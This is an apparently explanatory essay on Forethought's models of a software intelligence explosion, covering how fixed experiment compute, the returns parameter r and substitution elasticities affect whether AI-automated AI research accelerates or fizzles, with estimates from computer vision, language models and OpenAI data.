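# Compute bottlenecks in Forethought's analyses of a software intelligence explosion

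## The feedback loop and the two jobs compute does

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill 2025), published by the research group Forethought, divides this feedback loop according to what the AI improves. When AI writes better AI software, each round is delayed by about three months, the time a lab needs to train a new leading model. When AI designs better chips, each round is delayed by many months while factories adopt the designs and print a useful stock. When AI and robots build more chip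 factories, each round would take years.

The software loop has the shortest delay and will probably start earliest, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. If that loop alone can accelerate AI progress with a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The opposite is a fizzle, in which each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

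In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold hardware constant to find out whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion, though nobody at Forethought expects chip production to stop. They say that actual growth in chips would make an explosion more likely than their analysis implies. They give two reasons why it matters whether software is enough. If it is, a chip shortage would not prevent very sudden progress, and computing power, which most AI governance proposals track, would become a poor guide to what a lab's systems can do.

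### Compute, software and ASARA

AI developers make progress in two ways. They can use more computing power, or compute, either by spending more on chips or by getting better chips for the same money. GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, and the difference was mainly scale. Developers can also improve software, which in Forethought's usage covers everything other than compute: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the quality of the data, later fine-tuning, prompting, and the "scaffolding" of tools and helper programs around the finished model.

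Some software improvements let a lab do the same thing with less compute, and others let a model do something new. To put both on one scale, Eth and Davidson measure them by their effect on AI research. They count software as having doubled when AI's research output rises by as much as it would if the lab ran twice as many copies of its AI. A model that reasons better can therefore count as a doubling even if it needs as much compute to run.

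The loop closes when AI can do every task in AI research. Eth and Davidson call such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and describe them as able to stand in for any remote research employee at a leading AI company. This definition doesn't specify how much research labor the systems supply. A lab could meet it by replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore assume 30 AI copies for each human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Cognitive labor, the thinking that goes into research, rises 900-fold. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AIs doing the thinking of 900,000 people.

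The choice is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge. With a weak definition, say a tenfold rise in labor, the simulated explosion would begin slowly, and the model would leave out the effect of a chip supply that was still growing. With a strong one, say a 100,000-fold rise, much of the explosion would have to happen before the simulation started.

Numbers on this scale are possible because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that a lab with enough chips to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies on them, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But if early systems had to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand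 experts. Eth and Davidson expect the compute needed to match an expert to fall quickly, since the automated researchers would be working on making AI run on less compute, among other things.

Automated researchers find an improvement in software. That improvement lets the same chips do more research thinking, by running more, faster or more capable copies. These AIs then look for the next improvement. In the example of the 1,000-person company, one doubling of software is equivalent to going from 30,000 AIs to 60,000 with no new chips. Whether successive rounds come faster or slower depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Forethought expresses as a single number, the returns parameter r.

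### Running the researchers and running their experiments

In this loop, chips run both the automated researchers and the experiments they use to test their ideas. A fixed stock of chips limits both activities, but in different ways.

Compute becomes less of a limit on running AI researchers as software improves, because each gain yields more research thinking per chip. Davidson and Houlden build this into their equations by making cognitive labor L a constant multiple of the software level S. A lab may be short of researchers when it deploys ASARA, but each improvement reduces the shortage, and that reduction drives the feedback loop.

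Experiment compute, written C, keeps the same value throughout their simulation. At the moment of deployment the lab has 900 times as much thinking as before and exactly as much compute to test the results, so each unit of thinking has one nine-hundredth of its former share. After one doubling of software the share is one eighteen-hundredth. If researchers need experiments in order to make progress, they will spend more and more of their time waiting for results. This is why the bottleneck objection concerns experiments. (Better algorithms may also make each experiment cheaper, and much of the later dispute is about how far that helps.)

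The two jobs compete for the same chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimates the split for a leading AI company that automates its research during 2027. In the last quarter of that year, Dean expects 6% of the company's compute to run the AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments, up from 1% and 4% in 2024. Dean keeps the researchers' share at 6% because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of labor but too little compute for testing. Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess, and it should carry little weight as a prediction. It does illustrate the trade-off, which Davidson and Houlden leave out because their equations don't include a decision about how to divide the chips.

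Accounts of actual spending are scarce. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the training runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 10% of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research work. These figures are hard to reconcile with Dean's for OpenAI in 2024, in which training runs use 40% of all compute and experiments only 4%, but the categories do not match well. Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models as training and give no separate figure for experiments. They also measure dollars rather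 than compute used, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, their estimate fits the sceptics' view that the field spends most of its research budget finding out what works.

Economists have since made the same distinction between compute for running researchers and compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that supplies research labor, and explicitly sets aside whether experiment compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the two as separate inputs and lists each as a possible bottleneck. The concern about compute for running researchers fairly qualifies Forethought's picture, because that limit eases on its own only while software keeps improving fast enough to turn the same chips into more research labor.

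Labs also use chips to train new models, and Eth and Davidson treat this as a separate obstacle. A long training run delays the next generation of AI no matter how many experiments the lab can do. They argue that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

### The intuitive objection

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) presents the informal version of the compute bottleneck argument as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate of the software explosion. Davidson considers this argument the best objection to the idea.

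The sceptic starts from the fact that machine learning is an empirical field. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments take compute. A lab can use its compute more cleverly, but past a certain point, having more AIs write code for experiments doesn't help. The advocate accepts this but replies that a lab with fully optimized experiments could still sustain very fast progress. The sceptic disagrees because ideas get harder to find. Once researchers have found the easy ones, each further advance takes more experiments, which take more time on a fixed stock of chips.

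Suppose a lab's chips allow 1,000 experiments a month and its AI researchers plan so well that they waste none of them. If the next doubling of software takes 1,000 experiments and the one after that takes 2,000, the first will take one month and the second two. A bigger or smarter workforce would not speed up either doubling, because no experiments are being wasted.

The argument claims that the speed of progress has a ceiling and that progress slows down once the lab reaches it. Even if both claims are true, an explosion could still improve AI a great deal if the ceiling is far above today's pace. We can't determine by intuition how high the ceiling is, or whether an experiment will keep needing the same amount of compute while algorithms improve, as the example above implicitly assumes.

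People who expect an explosion also take compute bottlenecks seriously. Dean, whose projections reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, expects experiment compute to become an increasingly important bottleneck as AI automates research labor. The disagreement is mostly about when the shortage starts to matter and how much it slows progress.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes when a producer who is short of one can make up for it with the other. A power company that owns both gas and coal plants can burn more coal when gas runs short. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other. A delivery firm with ten vans gains almost nothing from hiring a hundredth driver.

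Cognitive labor and experiment compute are partly substitutes and partly complements. A researcher who thinks longer can use less compute by spotting a bug before a large run starts, choosing a smaller test that answers the same question, or stopping a failing run early. But some questions seem to need the compute however long the researcher thinks. For example, the only way to learn whether a design still works at the largest scale may be to build it at that scale.

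Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between the extremes, and the elasticity of substitution measures where. In the standard formula, inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, and the scarce input sets a hard limit. With experiment compute fixed, even unlimited labor cannot push research beyond a certain speed. At exactly one there is no such limit, though each addition of labor brings a smaller gain than the one before. Above one, labor could in principle replace compute entirely. Davidson, writing for Forethought, judges that the difference between an elasticity slightly below one and an elasticity of exactly one matters little while total labor is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, but matters a lot once it is 100,000 times or more.

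It is unclear whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labor are substitutes in the baseline version, but complements in the version that accounts for how large state-of-the-art models have become.

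### Forethought's three analyses

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a report on whether ASARA would set off a software intelligence explosion. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They consider two major obstacles, fixed compute for experiments and training time, and account for the first by lowering their estimate of r. They note in a footnote that a more sophisticated analysis would treat software progress as depending on both researchers and compute, and would try to estimate the elasticities.

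Davidson took up that problem in the research note of April 2025, which he updated in May. He considers only how much a shortage of compute would hold back an explosion that the returns to research would otherwise allow. Epoch AI had recently used estimates of substitution from other parts of the economy to argue that such a shortage could end an explosion early, and Davidson examines whether those estimates apply to AI research. Forethought labels the document a "rough research note", shared for feedback, and warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Davidson also writes that further research could change his mind.

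In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how fast and how far an explosion would go. They simulate the loop from the day a lab deploys ASARA, assuming no pauses for safety checks, legal review or human understanding. The results depend mainly on the size of the first jump in speed, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limit. Scarce experiment compute lowers the first two. The simulation sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly one, so it has no hard ceiling of the kind the April note examines. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" that rests partly on guesswork, and they think its broad conclusions are meaningful but put little faith in the specific numbers.

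## The returns parameter: when progress speeds up and when it fizzles

The returns parameter r measures how much research labor a lab gains from each software improvement relative to how much harder the next one is to find. Eth and Davidson first estimate r as if research required only thinking, then correct it for the shortage of experiment compute.

### A toy model of the feedback loop

They start with an imaginary lab that does research by writing papers, each adding the same small amount of progress. The lab begins with one AI, which can do every research task and writes one paper a month. The AIs never get smarter or faster, but after enough papers the lab can halve the compute each AI needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months.

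In the fizzle case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second needs 6 papers, which two AIs write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Because the number of AIs only doubles each time, every doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last.

In the explosion scenario, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs 3 papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half, down from two months for the first. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. If the number of papers doubled each time instead, every doubling would take two months, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down.

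| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers tripling (fizzle) | Papers doubling (steady) | Papers rising 1.5 times (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

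In the explosion, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. The series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … sums to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 8 months. The toy lab would therefore make infinite progress by the end of the eighth month if r stayed constant, but Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears physical limits.

### From papers to r

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work ever done in the field. If r is 2, doubling that total doubles software twice, a fourfold gain.

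The time each doubling takes follows from this definition in three steps.

1. For software to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If the field has done R units of work so far, the next doubling takes (2^(1/r) − 1) × R more.
2. By the end of that doubling the total has risen to 2^(1/r) × R. The following doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before it.
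3. The automated workforce has meanwhile doubled, so it does the work twice as fast.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last, because the work required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) while the workforce doubles. At r = 1 this ratio is one, so progress is steadily exponential. Doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. In the toy model, a tripling of papers corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and a 1.5-fold increase to an r of about 1.7.

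Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. With r = 0.7, that is 2.69 / 2, or about 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With r = 3, it is 1.26 / 2, or 0.63, so each doubling takes 63% as long.

Economists get the same threshold from a growth law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses this law to estimate r for several kinds of software. Under the law, the growth rate of software S is proportional to S^(−β) × I^λ, where I is research input. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how well research runs in parallel. When λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The returns parameter r is λ/β. If AI supplies all the research input, and that input grows in step with software,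 growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same condition.

The simple rule for doubling times assumes that λ equals 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If λ were 0.5, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last at r = 0.7, instead of 35% longer, and 79% as long at r = 3, instead of 63%. Inefficient parallel work therefore brings both cases closer to a steady pace but doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down. Eth and Davidson leave this effect out and expect it to be weaker among AIs than among people because copies of an AI can share what they know more easily.

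### A fizzle can start fast

Eth and Davidson assume that software takes one month to double when a lab first deploys ASARA, a figure they chose mainly for illustration. They estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, guessed that automated researchers would cut this to one or two months, and shortened it again to account for gains in capability.

If r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in 300 days, even though progress keeps slowing. The second year brings only about two more doublings. If r is 3, the first five doublings take about 73 days in total, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings by about day 81.

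For comparison, Eth and Davidson roughly estimated that leading AI systems were improving 64-fold a year in early 2025, with software contributing 16-fold and extra training compute fourfold. Progress in the first year of this fizzle would be roughly as fast, but without any new chips, and it would start from AI that could already do every job in AI research. They think that makes it more concerning than the same rate of progress today.

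The starting speed can matter more than r in the first year. In a more extreme case, Eth and Davidson assume a first doubling of three days and an r of 0.9. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year, which equals about five years of progress at the 2025 pace, taken here as six doublings a year. The second year adds about one and a half years of progress at that pace, and the third adds about one. A lab or government watching only the first few months could easily mistake this fizzle for an explosion.

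### Estimating r from past progress

Until now, people have done most of the thinking behind software progress, so r can be estimated before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of software with the growth of human research effort. The simplest method is to divide the first growth rate by the second, which gives an exact result when both have grown exponentially for a long time.

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision (image recognition) the most relevant case. The training efficiency of its algorithms doubled about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting unique authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of author numbers gives a returns parameter of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. A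 fuller statistical analysis gives a central estimate of 1.44, with a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for reinforcement learning, SAT solvers, linear programming and the open-source chess engine Stockfish. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error. SAT solvers are programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as scheduling production.

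| Area | Pace of software progress | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
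| Chess (Stockfish) | grew 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

Four of the five central estimates of r are above 1, but the one below 1, for chess, is based on by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, but only a single average rate of progress for each of the other areas. For those areas, they started from a very loose prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the one data point to narrow it. They call the conclusions tentative and warn that with so little data nobody can check whether the model fits.

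Some of the inputs are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The estimated rate of progress for SAT solvers combines a claim in another paper's abstract, that algorithms have contributed at least as much progress as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Progress in reinforcement learning here means needing less training data, which isn't the same as needing less compute. SAT solvers and linear programming don't typically use deep learning.

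Erdil and colleagues also measured research effort differently for chess, using the number of tests completed each day on Stockfish's shared testing platform. This is closer to a count of experiments than to a measure of thinking. For chess, simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times the result of the full analysis. Simple division came much closer in the other four areas, giving, for example, 1.66 instead of 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 1.51 instead of 1.08 for linear programming.

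Author counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort. A narrow count of a young field usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r. It is unclear which count to use when a field borrows ideas from its neighbors. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

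Eth and Davidson add two comparisons from outside AI. The typical algorithm for large problems has improved by about 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt". Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those figures may be too high because some of the gains attributed to research spending came from factory experience and economies of scale.

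*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the estimates by Erdil and colleagues as suggestive but not conclusive. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a value of 1.25 for software. This value summarizes the study by Erdil and colleagues, so it isn't a separate measurement.

### Training efficiency and the number of AI researchers

The computer vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one. If a lab halves the cost of training its current model and changes nothing else, it saves money on the next training run, but its chips can still run only the same number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that an r above 1 for training efficiency is therefore not direct evidence of an explosion.

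They give two reasons to treat training efficiency as a rough indicator anyway. First, OpenAI found that runtime and training efficiency had improved at almost the same rate in image recognition. The compute needed to run a system of given quality halved every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Second, a lab can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger and more capable model. If a smarter model helps research more than one that takes less compute to run, training efficiency could even understate the effect.

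Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, are more cautious in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They write that running efficiency maps most directly onto the size of an automated workforce, but that existing estimates of r for AI research all use training efficiency. Nobody knows how close r for running efficiency is to r for training efficiency. The paper's own calculation assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

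Some evidence suggests that running costs have fallen faster than training costs. Chan and colleagues cite price data showing that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this drop. A faster fall in running costs would point to a higher r for running efficiency, but only if the research effort behind it had grown no faster than effort on training.

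### Why Forethought raises the estimate

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision figure too low for AI software as a whole because it leaves out two sources of progress.

Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, and find ways to make them produce words faster. These gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Anthropic had informally estimated that post-training work was improving language models as much as a threefold yearly increase in training compute would, close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain it cited for training algorithms. If both kinds of progress are equally fast, software doubles twice as often for the same research effort, and r is twice as high. Eth and Davidson allow for r to increase by up to a factor of two.

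Efficiency figures leave out much of the value of new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think counting that value could plausibly double r again.

Applying both factors in full to 1.4 would give 5.6. Eth and Davidson's best guess is lower, at about 1 to 4, and they stress that the true value could be well above or below that range.

The factor for post-training has at least some data behind it, but it needs an assumption about effort. If post-training work attracted researchers faster than the rest of the field did, then research effort grew faster too, and r should rise by less than twofold. The factor for capabilities is a judgment. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, explain why capabilities could raise or lower r. More intelligent AI might help research far more than extra copies do, since even infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably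 achieve little, and that would raise r. But if research output should be measured by intelligence itself, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, r would be lower.

### Estimates for language models

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson's only evidence on r for language models was a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill published a full estimate later that year, using two measures of research effort.

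The first measure is the number of published papers on both natural language processing and deep learning. Using this measure, the central estimate for language models is about 1.9, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. This is the highest central estimate of the three areas Ho and Whitfill examined. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are lower, the lowest being about 1.2, and their ranges extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Residual connections, a standard part of modern language models, owe a great deal to work in computer vision.

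Ho and Whitfill's second measure uses OpenAI's resources from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. As the logarithmic rates the formula uses, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research input, based on how OpenAI divides its research spending, so research input grew at a rate of about 1.15. Dividing the efficiency rate by this gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. Dividing by staff growth alone would give about 1.3, but that assumes the extra compute contributed nothing.

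This measure has the opposite gap, because it leaves out everyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that work would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. The output figure is uncertain too, since Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of software progress but suspect that reasoning models may have sped it up.

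Neither result changes the March range much. The estimate from papers is in its lower half, and the estimate from OpenAI's resources is at its bottom edge. Values of 3 or 4 still depend on the multipliers for post-training and capabilities, which neither estimate tests. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported the unadjusted 1.2 to 1.9 from the paper counts as the main evidence, and mentioned the missing sources of progress only as reasons r might be higher.

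They also calculated that, with λ averaging 1.40 and β averaging 1.01 across the three areas, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows research.

The 17-month figure depends on λ, which can't be estimated precisely from the data. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Economists have tested the Jones law only where research input grew by a few percent a year, and both calculations apply it far outside that range.

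A further problem with all the estimates for AI is that research labor and computing power grew together throughout the years the data cover. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with some progress that came from the growing supply of chips, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower for a lab whose supply has stopped growing. Epoch AI similarly warned in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that a model driven by cognitive labor alone would overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter and software progress does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

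## How fixed compute lowers the returns parameter

Past growth in chips inflates the measured returns parameter, r, because progress that came from extra experiments is attributed to researchers' thinking. In a software intelligence explosion, thinking grows while compute stays fixed, so the relevant r is lower than the measured one.

Suppose a field's research workforce doubles every year, its compute for experiments quadruples, and the two inputs have equal weight. Each year, labor adds half a doubling to research input and compute adds a full doubling, so labor supplies only a third of the growth. Comparing software progress with headcount alone would therefore overstate the returns to labor threefold, and a measured r of 3 would correspond to a true r of 1.

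Erdil and colleagues warn about this problem. One of their examples of a badly chosen research input is a count of researchers that ignores the growing compute available for experiments. Statistical methods offer little help because they need periods in which the series moved apart. In the US productivity data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 yearly observations provided only about as much information as three for distinguishing the parameters of the growth law. The data on AI researchers and chips have the same weakness.

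The same problem affects the high values of r for computer hardware, about 5 to 7. Eth and Davidson point out that chip companies spent much of their growing research budgets on more expensive experiments rather than more researchers. An explosion depends on researcher labor alone, so those values are not a fair comparison for software.

### The March correction

Eth and Davidson begin with the pessimistic possibility that hardware growth was the main cause of past software progress, and that most of the gains would stop without it. They then list ways around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, though this effect has its own complications. Labs could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI could predict certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research could also shift toward fine-tuning,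 prompting and scaffolding, which generally need little compute.

Eth and Davidson's most speculative suggestion is that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems they design explicitly, perhaps with no training. This would reverse a trend of several decades, in which methods that exploited more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge. They think the trend arguably arose because compute grew exponentially while research labor grew much more slowly. With compute fixed and labor multiplying, methods that use a lot of labor should become more competitive.

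A lab that uses these workarounds will probably progress more slowly than one with enough compute, even if it never stops, and Eth and Davidson expect this to reduce r substantially.

Forethought gives another reason to expect lower returns. While hardware was growing, each larger generation of computers let researchers look for algorithms that work only at that scale. Nobody had looked there before, so easy discoveries remained, and these kept progress going. A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to keep searching at the same scale, where the easy discoveries may run out much sooner.

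To account for constant hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from about 1 to 4 down to about 0.5 to 2, without calculating the size of the cut. The true value would be toward the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and toward the upper end if prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. The original range was entirely at or above 1, the threshold for an explosion, while the new range is centered on it on a logarithmic scale. Forethought calls the question open and suggests checking whether past advances such as the transformer depended on rapidly growing hardware.

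### The August chain of estimates

In August, Davidson and Houlden replaced the range with a median, which they reached by adjusting the computer vision estimate five times. Two of the adjustments concern compute.

| Step | Calculation | Median r | Concerns fixed compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | starting point | 1.4 | No |
| Efficient training also yields smarter models | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 | No |
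| Improvements made after training | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 | No |
| No growth in compute for experiments | judgment | 3 | Yes |
| No new hardware scales to exploit | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 | No |

To account for smarter models, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the AI workforce a doubling of training efficiency is worth. A lab can use the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. That model does more with each unit of computation. It also takes less computation to run than its effective size would suggest, which they count as half a doubling. The total is about 1.7 doublings based on small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 based on studies of human productivity. They give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2.

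They multiply by 1.45 to account for work done after training. Such work can make models think faster but may bring sharply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. The result is 4, the top of the range that Eth and Davidson gave in March before lowering it to account for fixed compute.

Growing compute has let researchers run more GPT-3-sized experiments every year, which helped software progress. The reduction from 4 to 3 reflects the loss of that growth when a lab's chips are fixed. Davidson and Houlden keep the reduction small for two reasons. First, they think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. The number of these has not risen, because leading models have grown along with the chip supply, so past progress did not depend on running more of them. Second, they think experiments limit post-training work much less.

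Davidson and Houlden lower r from 3 to 1.7 to account for the loss of new hardware scales. The starting estimate rests on a 9-month doubling time for image recognition, while OpenAI's 16-month figure tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They reason that the OpenAI figure excludes discoveries that help only at larger scales, so they multiply r by 9/16. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. OpenAI was therefore tracking progress at a shrinking scale, and progress at a constant scale might be slightly faster.

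This ratio is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because the two doubling times cover different years and come from different methods. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with hardware. Davidson and Houlden also apply the ratio to the whole estimate, although it describes only training algorithms. If post-training work depends less on hardware scale, they have lowered r too much. On the other hand, using the slower doubling time with the same growth in authors would lower the starting r for computer vision to about 0.8 before any adjustment. The case for an explosion would then rest entirely on the multipliers for smarter models and post-training work.

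The final reduction, from 1.7 to 1.2, comes instead from the assumption that r declines steadily as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden put those limits about ten orders of magnitude away, so each order of magnitude of progress lowers r by 0.17. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5 before ASARA exists. They omit this reduction and use 1.7 in a variant of the simulation that begins earlier and follows the approach to ASARA.

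Without the two compute steps, the median estimate of r would be about 2.8 instead of 1.2, if the last step still reduced it by the same proportion. Davidson and Houlden draw r from between 0.4 and 3.6, a third of their median and three times it, so they are far from certain that r is above 1.

An appendix to their paper checks whether the result depends on counting gains from smarter models. Looking only at the compute needed to run AI, they lower the estimate of 1.4 to about 1, because better training efficiency may reduce the compute needed to run AI by less than it reduces the compute needed for training. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this check leaves out both compute reductions, which at full strength would lower the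 range to about 0.4 to 0.9. That may be too large a reduction, since testing a way to run a model more efficiently often takes less compute than training a new one. Still, the appendix doesn't show that efficiency gains alone would cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

### The August law of motion

The growth law behind the measured estimates has a single research input. Davidson and Houlden divide that input into cognitive labor L and experiment compute C. Leaving out constants, their model has three equations:

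- Software S grows by R^λ × S^(1−β) per unit of time.
- Research input R is L^α × C^(1−α).
- Cognitive labor L is proportional to S.

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is labor's weight in research, and compute's weight is 1 − α. At α = 0.5, doubling labor while compute stays fixed raises research input by about 41%, and doubling both labor and compute doubles it. This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which has an elasticity of substitution of one. As before, λ is the discount for working in parallel and β is the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

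Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software, R^λ × S^(−β). Substituting for R turns this into L^(λα) × C^(λ(1−α)) × S^(−β). Labor is proportional to software and compute never changes, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λα−β), and the time to the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β−λα). Doublings get shorter only if λα is larger than β. The returns parameter is therefore

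r = λα/β

In the one-input version, r was λ/β. Holding compute fixed multiplies r by α, because labor is then the only part of research input that can grow.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. With β = 0.25, these give r = 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2. Davidson and Houlden draw values for r and the product λα, which together determine β, so they don't estimate β separately.

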